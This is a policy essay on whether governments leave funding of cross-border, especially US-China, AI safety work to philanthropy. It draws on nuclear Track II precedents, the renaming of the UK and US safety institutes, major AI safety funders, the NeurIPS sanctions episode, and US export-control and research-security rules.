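# Private funding of cross-border AI safety work that governments avoid

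## Cross-border AI safety work and the question of who pays for it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. Much of this work is technical research. Scientists test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, look for training methods that make models follow their instructions, and develop ways for one country to check another's claims about its AI systems. The rest is meetings where experts compare their views of the risks, and training for people new to the field. AI safety work is cross-border when it involves people or institutions in more than one country.

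Scientists usually cooperate across borders because a researcher in one country knows something that a researcher in another would like to know. Cooperation between rival states is harder to explain. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) collects the usual reasons. Two of these researchers work for the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, so they are not neutral observers. Some risks cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. Some projects cost more than one state wants to pay. And a country that leads in a technology may give a safety device to its rival, because an accident there would hurt the leading country too. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. A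 method that reliably stopped an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval might be worth sharing for the same reason, so long as it revealed no commercial or military secrets.

That proviso raises several problems. Safety research can make AI systems more capable as well as safer, and the rival may gain more from this than the leader does. Tests of what a model knows about weapons draw on information that governments guard. A partner acting in bad faith could hide a back door in jointly built software. Such worries lead easily to the claim that national-security policy and export controls, which require a licence before certain technology goes abroad, leave the funding of cross-border AI safety work mainly to philanthropy.

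The claim is plausible, and the recent history of the United States and China seems at first to support it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, scientists in the two countries have cooperated a good deal, while their governments have cooperated very little. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it has remained the largest since, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. The two presidents did not discuss AI at a meeting until 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss it, and that November the two leaders agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

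But a count of co-authors doesn't show who paid them. Many academics in both countries receive public salaries, so governments presumably funded some of this cooperation without choosing to.

### Kinds of dialogue, kinds of cooperation

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Official dialogue, or Track I, takes place between serving officials acting in that role, and governments do hold such talks about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations held in Geneva in July 2026, was mostly Track I, since all 193 member states had a seat, though companies, academics and civil society groups also attended. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States took part only at working level. China, meanwhile, is building a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed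 the agreement to establish it.

Track II dialogue is unofficial dialogue between experts or former officials who do not speak for their governments. When serving officials also attend in a private capacity, it is usually called Track 1.5. Participants can suggest ideas that diplomats could not, because what they say commits nobody. They can produce a consensus statement, which they draft and sign together. Its influence depends on who signs it and who reads it.

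"Unofficial" describes the standing of the participants, whoever funds the meeting. A foreign ministry can pay for a Track II meeting, and a foundation can pay for a meeting that serving officials attend. Assuming that unofficial meetings are privately funded makes philanthropy's share look larger than the evidence warrants.

The word "cooperation" needs similar care. Bucknall and colleagues use it as the general term for both coordination and collaboration, while conceding that scholars have not settled on one usage. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue those goals separately. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, without undertaking any joint work. In collaboration, the parties work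 together, as the American and British safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise.

Coordination between scientists can be fairly cheap, because somebody only has to pay for flights, hotels and interpreters, and each side then does its own research with its own funds. Collaboration needs money on both sides for as long as the project lasts, and it usually gives each partner a closer look at what the other knows. A government might be relaxed about coordination but alarmed by collaboration.

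### Two safety institutes change their names

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States each had one, and both governments renamed theirs in 2025.

Britain moved first, on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on AI's use in chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

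Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change" under its new name, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* instead interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign of a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. At least on cross-border research, later events favour Kyle and Hogarth. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a global grant programme for research on making AI systems follow human intent and stay under human control. Its backers include Canada's AI safety institute, the British public research funder UK Research and Innovation, and private bodies such as Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. The project has since announced its first 60 awards, and its funding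 has grown from just over £15 million to £27 million.

Kyle said more about whom the work was for. Ten days after Munich, he gave his reasons in a written statement, which the UK Parliament published as *AI Security Institute* (2025). He wrote that the institute would test models from any country and that its research would be "shared with our allies", and he called for the democratic world to rally together to keep its lead in AI. The statement expresses a fairly clear preference about partners but does not exclude anyone else. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, as part of the reorganisation described in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (July 2026). Its present mission is to equip "governments" with a scientific understanding of the risks, and it does not specify which governments.

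The American change was sharper. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had gone on "under the guise of national security". CAISI would be the AI industry's main point of contact in government, help companies develop voluntary standards, and test their models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess the AI systems of "adversaries", looking for back doors and foreign influence, and coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

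The US Department of Commerce listed six tasks for CAISI, one of which concerns dealings with other governments. That task is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The list does not include joint research with foreign scientists.

The centre has since changed its name again. President Trump issued an executive order to rename AI "super intelligence", and *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at the space agency. By November 2026 the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had a page headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It lists nearly the same tasks as before, almost word for word. One of its news items, which still uses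 the older abbreviation, reports an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. American public money does therefore pay for the study of Chinese AI, more or less as a rival's technology.

Both governments now justify this spending on national security grounds. In these announcements, neither government banned work with Chinese scientists or offered to pay for it.

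### The private funders

Private money for AI safety comes from large foundations, rich individuals, and pooled funds that combine gifts from many donors, though these categories overlap. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder and has the staff and programmes of a big foundation. The technology news site TNW reports that Coefficient has given about $7 billion since 2014, and that nearly all the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* gives mostly to work on existential risk from AI. The Transformative AI Fund is a small pooled fund that accepts both donations and applications. The OpenAI Foundation is a newer funder, and its wealth depends on OpenAI, one of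 the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise.

The best first-hand figures on the scale of funding come from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

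Only an estimate exists for all funders together. The version of the bulletin on Manifund, a website through which donors make grants, lists thirteen funders, whose 2025 figures add up to about $566 million. This sum is rough because some money is counted twice, since one listed funder gives to another, and because the bulletin lists $409 million for Coefficient, while Coefficient itself reports $351 million. Using the lower figure reduces the total to about $508 million. Half a billion dollars is a fair round figure for 2025, and the same list implies about $1.85 billion for 2026 if every funder gives what the compiler expects. These totals cover AI safety in general, including purely domestic research, and the share that goes to cross-border work is unknown.

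### What the claim could mean

"Left mainly to philanthropy" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

If saying that governments avoid cross-border AI safety work means that they do not pay for it, the claim is false as a general statement, since British and Canadian public bodies support the Alignment Project. It could still hold for particular kinds of work, such as meetings with Chinese scientists or fellowships in poorer countries. Even there, a lack of government funding does not show that security policy is the reason. Before the Geneva dialogue, the United Nations asked governments and others to rank their priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. A ministry may decline to fund a safety workshop because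 it would rather spend the money on something else.

A much stronger claim is that governments forbid the people they fund to do the work. Supporting it requires a specific rule, including its wording and what it covers. The guidance that Bucknall and colleagues describe consists mostly of requests that academics look into their partners, check sanctions lists and consider how others might misuse the results. These requests are a burden but fall well short of a ban. Some rules apply only to government grants, while others, including export controls, bind private foundations as well as ministries. If a rule of the second kind prohibits a project, philanthropists can't legally take it on either.

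The last possibility is that governments do pay, but only among allies, or only after private money has started the work. Kyle's statement to Parliament fits the claim about allies quite well. The Alignment Project counts against the claim about timing, because a government institute set it up and private backers joined at the launch. But this is only one programme, and testing the claim properly requires knowing who paid in the first year of each case and who paid later.

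How this could change depends on which explanation is true. If governments merely choose not to pay, a new minister could change that with one budget. If a rule prohibits them from paying, a new minister would not be enough, and someone would have to rewrite the rule. If governments are waiting for private donors to go first, philanthropy serves as seed money and succeeds when governments take over the funding.

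Four questions help to tell these situations apart in any given case:

- Who pays for what? A single meeting may have one donor for the travel, another for the organisers' salaries, and a university that lends the hall.
- Which governments take part? Sending an official, hosting a session and writing a cheque are different acts, and a government can do any one of them without the others.
- What stops public money? The answer may be a law, a condition in a grant contract, an official's caution, or the fact that nobody ever asked.
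- What happens if the donor leaves?

On either version of the 2025 figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about seven of every ten dollars on Manifund's list, and most of its money comes from one couple. New donors are reducing that share. The bulletin projects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, after nothing in 2025. But TNW points out that much of the coming money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and to Anthropic's founders and employees, so the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies would rise and fall with the value of those same companies.

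## Two nuclear precedents for private money between rival states

In nuclear arms control, private donors have started work that a government later took over and revived work that a government had dropped. In 1986 an American environmental group raised money to place seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. In 2023 philanthropists paid to restart nuclear weapons talks between American and Chinese experts. A US defence agency had funded the talks for about fifteen years.

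### Could anyone verify a test ban?

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, because they suspected that one side could cheat without the other noticing. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT, but by 1986 the United States had still not ratified it. By then Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had stopped Soviet testing and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration replied that the moratorium was propaganda and that nobody could verify it.

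Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), thought he could answer the point about verification. An underground explosion sends waves through the rock, and seismometers record them much as they record earthquakes. Seismologists estimate the explosion's power from the size of the waves, and the pattern helps them tell a bomb from an earthquake. Large tests register on instruments thousands of kilometres away, but small ones are harder to detect, especially if the bomb is in a cavern, which muffles the signal. Faint signals are easier to pick out from nearby, but Western seismologists had never been close to the Soviet site. According to a later grant description on Grantome, a database of research awards, all their earlier recordings from the wider region came from stations to the south, in Iran, Afghanistan and India. The waves had to cross tectonically active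 regions to reach those stations.

Cochran first thought of putting stations around the American test site in Nevada. In CNDSI's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), published by an oral history project at Columbia University, he recalled that he soon realised nobody would fund a scheme that seemed to favour the Soviet Union, and that a colleague suggested monitoring both countries instead.

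On 28 May 1986 NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three stations around each country's main test site. Researchers from three American universities set up the first Soviet station on 9 July, according to the scientific notice *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. They began with temporary instruments at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 180 kilometres from the test site. The permanent stations would have high-frequency seismometers at the bottom of 300-foot boreholes. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that these stations would detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons, less than a ten-thousandth of the 1974 limit.

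But the Soviet authorities had a condition, and the American team arrived in Moscow with 20 tons of equipment and no permission to go on to Kazakhstan. Cochran and Evgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president, resolved this by signing a memorandum stating that the research could succeed without recording nuclear weapons tests. The project therefore demonstrated access better than detection. The stations showed that the Soviet Union would admit foreign instruments, and they yielded data on how seismic waves travel through the local rock. The American team set off a chemical explosion to test the sensitivity of the Nevada instruments, but a sceptic could still object that recording an explosion on an agreed date is easier than detecting a hidden one.

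The seismologists have since turned out to be largely right on the technical question. *Historic Soviet nuclear test site offers insights for today's nuclear monitoring* (2008) quotes one of them, Paul Richards, as saying that "we can do a very good job indeed" of monitoring nuclear tests with seismological and other data.

### Who paid, and what Washington did

NRDC estimated that the first year would cost $2.4 million, making the project its largest ever. Cochran told CNDSI that a group of funders happened to be meeting in New York when he and his colleagues got home from Moscow. The scientists described the agreement to them and left with half a million dollars from each of three foundations, which he did not name, and more money came later.

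Only the American side of this arrangement used private money. The Soviet side built the three permanent stations on its territory, and the Soviet Academy was a state body. Some of the American money was also public. The US government would not sponsor the stations, but the US National Science Foundation grant listed on Grantome paid for research on their data.

The administration's goals stood in the way of official sponsorship, though no law seems to have prohibited it. The administration opposed joining the moratorium and was pressing for better ways to measure large explosions, so that it could ratify the 1974 treaty. Its preferred method was CORRTEX, which the American weapons laboratories had developed. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the warhead and run a cable down it. When the warhead explodes, they calculate its yield from how fast the shock wave travels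 along the cable. CORRTEX requires the testing country to let foreigners work right beside its bomb, whereas a seismometer can stand well outside the test site.

The State Department was relaxed about NRDC's project. Before the first trip to Moscow, Cochran and NRDC's chairman briefed John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, who replied with a short letter asking them to keep American policies in mind. They took this as permission. But Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, criticised the project in public, and the administration put a condition on visas. Soviet seismologists could visit the proposed station sites in Nevada only if they also agreed to watch an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX. The Soviet side replied that seismologists were the wrong people to send for that. A Soviet team was due in the United States in November 1986 to help choose the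 sites, but it could not visit them. The administration eventually relented, and Velikhov led a delegation to Nevada.

NRDC also reported "quiet encouragement and assistance" from people inside the executive branch, so the government was not of one mind.

### Did the private project cause the official one?

In 1988 the American and Soviet governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side used CORRTEX to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The earlier private project may have led to this official one. Amramina and Pilipenko come close to saying so in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), where they argue that the seismologists' success and the finding that the Soviet Union had kept to the 150-kiloton limit, contrary to its critics' allegations, got stalled negotiations moving. Jeffrey Hughes, the former US official who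 interviewed Cochran, called the official experiment "sort of an outgrowth" of the earlier work.

The dates fit poorly with the view that the private scientists inspired the official experiment. Reagan invited the Soviets to a CORRTEX demonstration in April 1986, the month before NRDC signed anything in Moscow. This comes from a status report by NRDC itself, which had no reason to play down its own importance. One would also expect an experiment inspired by the private scientists to centre on seismometers, but the governments built it around CORRTEX, which Perle had been using as a reason to keep Soviet seismologists out of Nevada. The experiment was also meant to make the old limit on large tests enforceable, while NRDC wanted a ban. Seismologists did tell Cochran that their instruments measured the 1988 explosions more accurately than CORRTEX did, but he added that he did not know whether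 this was true.

So the American part of the official experiment did not originate with NRDC. It is harder to judge whether NRDC's project led the Soviets to take part. Moscow had still not taken up Reagan's invitation in November 1986, but it had done so by 1988, after allowing American scientists to work near its most secret test site. Viktor Mikhailov, a senior figure in the Soviet weapons programme, sat silently through the May 1986 workshop that produced the NRDC agreement, and he later took part in the Joint Verification Experiment. Perhaps familiarity with the private project made the official one easier to accept. But Gorbachev's policy of openness could explain why the Soviets agreed to both, and Cochran says that Velikhov used the private project to promote that policy. The private project came first and probably helped, but showing that the official experiment would not have happened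 without it would require evidence of how the Soviet leadership reached its decision, which the recollections of American participants cannot provide.

The project's effect on Congress is a little easier to trace. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, the first time it had adopted a binding moratorium. NRDC claimed some of the credit because, it said, several moderate members had seen the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes were changing. The provision did not survive negotiations with the Senate.

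The government did take over the stations themselves. NRDC had told the administration in 1986 that it was interested in handing over the project. Some years later Christopher Paine, who worked for Senator Edward Kennedy, drafted legislation that quietly moved it to the Air Force. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography had been running the stations under contract to NRDC, and the Air Force paid it to continue for another year or two. Much the same happened with the unofficial workshops on securing and dismantling nuclear weapons that NRDC helped to organise from 1990. Cochran told CNDSI that "we were no longer needed" once American and Russian weapons laboratories began to cooperate directly.

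These handovers worked because an official body wanted the product and could easily take it over. The Air Force had a use for the data, and Scripps could do the same work for a new funder.

Donors could pay for seismometers on ordinary land in Nevada, but another of NRDC's proposals required access to warheads, which they couldn't buy. As Ukraine prepared to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, Cochran and his colleagues designed a way for Americans and Russians to verify the dismantling together without revealing how the weapons worked. The general in charge of the warheads said he would take part only if the US government was directly involved. The US government did not want Russians near American warheads, so the proposal went no further.

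### A dialogue on the Pentagon's budget

The Chinese case began with public money. In the early 2000s American officials knew little about how China thought about nuclear weapons, and the two governments did not discuss the subject. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) describes how the United States decided to sponsor unofficial discussions instead. The first took place in 2004, and later rounds alternated between Beijing and Hawaii. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, took over as the American organiser after the first couple of years. The talks were a Track 1.5 dialogue because serving officials and military officers attended in a private capacity.

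The money came "almost entirely" from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the US Defense Department that deals with weapons of mass destruction. CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, says the agency enlisted several institutes as conveners over the years. The paperwork often lists military schools. Cossa (2017), in *In Search of Organizing Principle*, acknowledges a Navy grant through the Naval Postgraduate School. Pacific Forum's *A Realistic Way Forward for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship* acknowledges support from the agency and a programme at the Air Force Academy for a round in Beijing attended by some 80 people. The Chinese partners were two think tanks, one affiliated with the army and one with the foreign ministry.

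For fifteen years the American military paid for unofficial talks with a rival because it wanted to know what the other side was thinking. The subject was at least as sensitive as any in AI safety. This is strong evidence against the view that governments leave such talks to philanthropists.

The talks were slow to produce results. Chinese participants brought stilted talking points to the early rounds, and the two sides took three to five years to trust each other enough to speak frankly. They also needed four or five years to agree on what basic words meant. "Deterrence", for instance, suggested blackmail to the Chinese, who looked alarmed when Americans spoke of strengthening it. From the late 2000s, Chinese delegates began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. Officers from China's nuclear missile force, who had stayed away at first, began sitting along the back wall,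 then moved to the table, and some presented papers.

David Santoro and Robert Gromoll, who made these judgements, both had a stake in the dialogue. Santoro helped to organise it, Gromoll attended many rounds and used to work at the State Department, and the agency that had funded the talks also sponsored their review. This makes their admission of failure more credible than their praise. The dialogue failed in its main American aim, which was to prepare for official talks, and may even have hindered them. After repeated American requests for official talks, the Chinese began to reply that none were needed because the unofficial ones were going so well. American officials warned that they might stop funding the unofficial talks.

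Chinese participation then faltered. In 2018 the Chinese hosts said they were not ready to hold the autumn meeting in Beijing. In May 2019 no missile-force officers came to Hawaii. When the hosts did not commit to a meeting that autumn either, the American sponsor gave them until March 2020 to reschedule, but they did not do so.

Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a Reuters report, gives a shorter account, in which the Trump administration "pulled funding in 2019". The two accounts are compatible, but the shorter one suggests that a government abandoned a dialogue, while the longer one suggests that it used its money to press a reluctant partner, who didn't respond. China Focus' *Finding Firmer Ground* gives some support to the longer account, since it blames the unresponsiveness of Chinese officials and the failure to bring about official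 talks, and says that matters got worse during Trump's presidency. In both accounts, the spending was legal. The agency had paid for the dialogue for years and stopped as a matter of policy.

### The $200,000 rescue

The money that revived the dialogue came through Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* dates the $200,000 grant to September 2023 and classes it as "advised", meaning that the fund's managers found and assessed the project, while outside philanthropists paid for it separately. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies' Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* groups the dialogue with several talks about AI that the charity and its members have funded.

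Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* tells donors that the only bilateral US-China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues "faced collapse due to funding gaps" until the grant allowed it to resume. This fundraising appeal leaves out the trouble in Beijing. By 2023 the dialogue had been suspended for about four years, only partly for lack of money.

The word "only" also deserves some caution. Reuters reports that other semi-official talks had resumed after the pandemic without going into nuclear weapons in detail, so the claim may have been right in 2023. But funders have made similar claims before. Hewlett Foundation's *Stanford University* (2011) records a $199,697 grant for a dialogue at Stanford, which the foundation called the only one to deal specifically with China's militarily relevant nuclear strategy. At that time, the Defense Department was paying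 for regular talks in Beijing and Hawaii on much the same subject.

Talks resumed in March 2024, when about half a dozen Americans met a Chinese delegation for two days in a Shanghai hotel. The Chinese said they would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan because they were sure of winning there by conventional means. They also said China still held to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and was not seeking to match the American arsenal. Nobody outside the Chinese government can check these assurances, and the Pentagon had come to a different view about Taiwan a few months earlier. Still, the Americans had raised their concerns directly with people who knew Chinese policy well.

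The private grant only partly restored the old dialogue, which changed from Track 1.5 to Track II. The Chinese delegation consisted of scholars and analysts, including several former army officers, and the American delegation consisted of scholars and former officials. The State Department knew about the meeting but did not take part. Washington was still interested, and its spokesperson called such talks potentially "beneficial", though no substitute for formal negotiations. Santoro said that the US government would receive a confidential report, so it was still getting much of what it had once paid for, from a meeting that philanthropists had helped to finance.

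The restarted dialogue also cannot be credited with producing official talks. The two governments held a round on nuclear arms in November 2023, four months before the Shanghai meeting, and by June 2024 the official channel had stalled again.

### One funder or several

For its first fifteen years the dialogue depended on one agency for money, and when the agency stopped paying, detailed talks on nuclear weapons stopped for almost five years. Some contact continued, including a meeting of academics from both countries in Beijing in autumn 2019. The Carnegie Corporation of New York later funded *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, in which Santoro sets out the lessons. But it took a long time for anyone to pay for the meetings themselves, even though $200,000 is trivial for a defence ministry and modest for a large foundation.

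The dialogue now looks less exposed. Carnegie Corporation's *Pacific Forum International* (2024) records two years of general support for the institute from December 2024, part of which funds research for the talks with China. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) lists a further $250,000 for a new dialogue that includes Russia. Santoro was still discussing the US-China talks as ongoing in January 2026, at a meeting described in JIIA's *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026). NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, has also begun a second channel, a two-year project with a Shanghai institute on how each country misreads the other's nuclear moves.

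Foundations can leave as abruptly as governments do. The MacArthur Foundation, long a major funder of work on nuclear risks, decided to leave the field. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected this to leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even allowing for new donors. Several remaining funders, including Founders Pledge, have since pooled their money in a consortium. Carnegie Corporation's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026) reports that the first round gave $5.44 million to 12 projects out of nearly 500 applications, which roughly covers one year of the gap Toma predicted.

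Pooled funding protects a dialogue when one funder withdraws support, provided that the others don't withdraw at the same time. It helps much less with the difficulty that came first in the Chinese case, because a new sponsor can take over seismometers and their staff, but it can continue a dialogue only if the other government still lets its experts attend.

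## Which rules bind government money and which bind every funder

A private non-profit foundation in California runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest AI research conference. On 23 March 2026 the foundation published a handbook for authors that excluded some institutions on legal grounds. Four days later, after Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, it apologised and narrowed the rule.

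WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* gives the fullest account. Citing US sanctions, the handbook stated that NeurIPS could not provide services, including "peer review, editing, and publishing", to organisations under sanctions, and it linked to a government database of them. According to WIRED, the database covered the Entity List (the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports of controlled items need a licence) and another list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Researchers at Huawei and Tencent, who regularly present work at the conference, would have lost the right to submit papers, as would researchers at some Russian and Iranian organisations.

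The China Computer Federation objected on 25 March. It asked Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026), and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list. The China Association for Science and Technology, a government-affiliated body for scientists and engineers, stopped paying for scholars to attend and said it would not count papers from the 2026 conference when assessing researchers for funding. NeurIPS had good reason to listen, because researchers with a Chinese academic background had written roughly half of the papers presented in 2025, according to an estimate by The Economist cited in WIRED.

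NeurIPS (2026) said in its apology that it had linked to a government tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that the tool was a search page run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions office.

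The replacement rule, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and anyone the foundation reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with them. SDNs are people and organisations whose property the Treasury has blocked, and Americans may not deal with them without permission. According to WIRED, the list is used mainly for terrorist groups and criminal organisations, though Global Times counts 873 Chinese entities on it. The new rule also wrongly places OFAC, the Treasury office that maintains the list, in the State Department. Global Times quotes the SDN wording as part of the original handbook, so the text may have been narrow from the start and only the link too broad.

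NeurIPS may still be doing more than the law requires. Its new rule treats peer review and editing as services that it must refuse to an SDN. But according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), OFAC clarified in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copy-editing are permissible, and that the risk begins when an editor substantially rewrites a sanctioned party's work or becomes its co-author. That guidance grew out of a dispute about authors in embargoed countries, and it may not settle the position of someone the Treasury has named individually. A conference foundation has little reason to find out, because breaking sanctions law could be ruinous for it, while turning away a few papers does it almost no harm.

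The same caution did it much more harm when applied to half the Chinese technology industry, and the correction has not fully repaired the damage. In April CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). CAST had said, however, that it would acknowledge a paper's academic impact if a Chinese academic society vouched for it, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026).

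So private bodies are subject to sanctions law, but it restricted NeurIPS much less than the organisation first thought. According to WIRED, the United States limits business with the organisations in the database but has no rules about their academic publishing or conference participation. A funder of AI safety work also has to distinguish what a list prohibits from what it merely makes people nervous about.

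### Rules that bind every funder

Export controls apply to the exporter, whoever is paying. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department regulate exports of items under US jurisdiction and keep a list of foreign persons it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). "Items" include software and technical information as well as goods, so sending an email can be an export.

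A conversation can also count as an export, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a researcher in Boston shows a Chinese visitor a controlled chip design on her screen, she has exported it to China. US permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

The fundamental research exclusion exempts research results from export control if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. Information that is already public is also exempt. Most academic work on AI safety therefore needs no licence, even when Chinese scientists take part, because researchers put it online as soon as they can.

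Researchers can forfeit the exclusion, though, most easily by signing a contract that lets a sponsor block publication. They also forfeit it if they accept government limits on who may see the results. They can still let a sponsor delay publication briefly, but only to check for its own confidential information or apply for a patent. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, not confidential material that a company lends to the project or the hardware on which the project runs.

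Export law gives the least protection to the AI safety work that the two countries most need to discuss discreetly. Suppose a team discovers a reliable way to make a model give instructions for growing a dangerous virus. A responsible team might publish the general finding but withhold the method. Once it decides to keep the method secret, the exclusion no longer covers it, and sharing it with a foreign colleague may require a licence. A foundation that insists on approving publications for safety reasons creates the same problem for its grantees.

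The Entity List tightens the export rules for particular recipients. Commerce added Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, and linked both to China's military. People from both organisations have signed statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Sending either organisation anything subject to the export rules requires a licence, even ordinary technology that could otherwise go to China freely, and Commerce refuses applications by default. But the listing does not prohibit meeting their staff, reading their papers or signing a statement with them.

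Commerce has also tried to extend the list to companies that listed organisations own. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would apply the same restrictions to any entity that is at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties, individually or together. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that an exporter who could not determine a partner's ownership might have to apply for a licence. Soon after the rule took effect, the government suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. A charity planning a meeting for next spring can't be sure whether the rule will apply by then.

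The newest restriction covers remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau announced it in November 2026, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could sometimes rent time on them in another country. Data centres that use controlled chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule would affect a donor who wanted to rent a large cluster in a third country for a safety team at a Chinese company. It probably would not affect small experiments, depending on what "significant" turns out to mean.

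Sanctions are simpler and stricter. An American person or organisation may not give money, goods or services to anyone on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), or to organisations at least half owned by SDNs. A funder that breaks the ban is liable even if it meant well. In principle, the Treasury can license a particular project.

### Conditions that follow government money

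Research-security conditions on government grants bind only the people who take the money, so a researcher can often avoid them by finding another funder. Unlike export controls and sanctions, these conditions can therefore push work towards philanthropists.

The Defense Department, now renamed the Department of War, has the firmest ban already in place. It keeps the Section 1286 list of foreign institutions that it regards as a risk to American research. The July 2026 version names 130 academic and research institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to Smith (2026), *DOW Names 130 Foreign Institutions in Updated Tech Transfer Watch List*. Congress's defence act for fiscal 2025 prohibits the department from funding universities that carry out fundamental research in collaboration with these institutions, according to a summary by AAU, the association of leading American research universities,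 and the act for 2026 extends the restrictions. A university can therefore lose its defence funding for collaborating with them on work that export law exempts as fundamental research.

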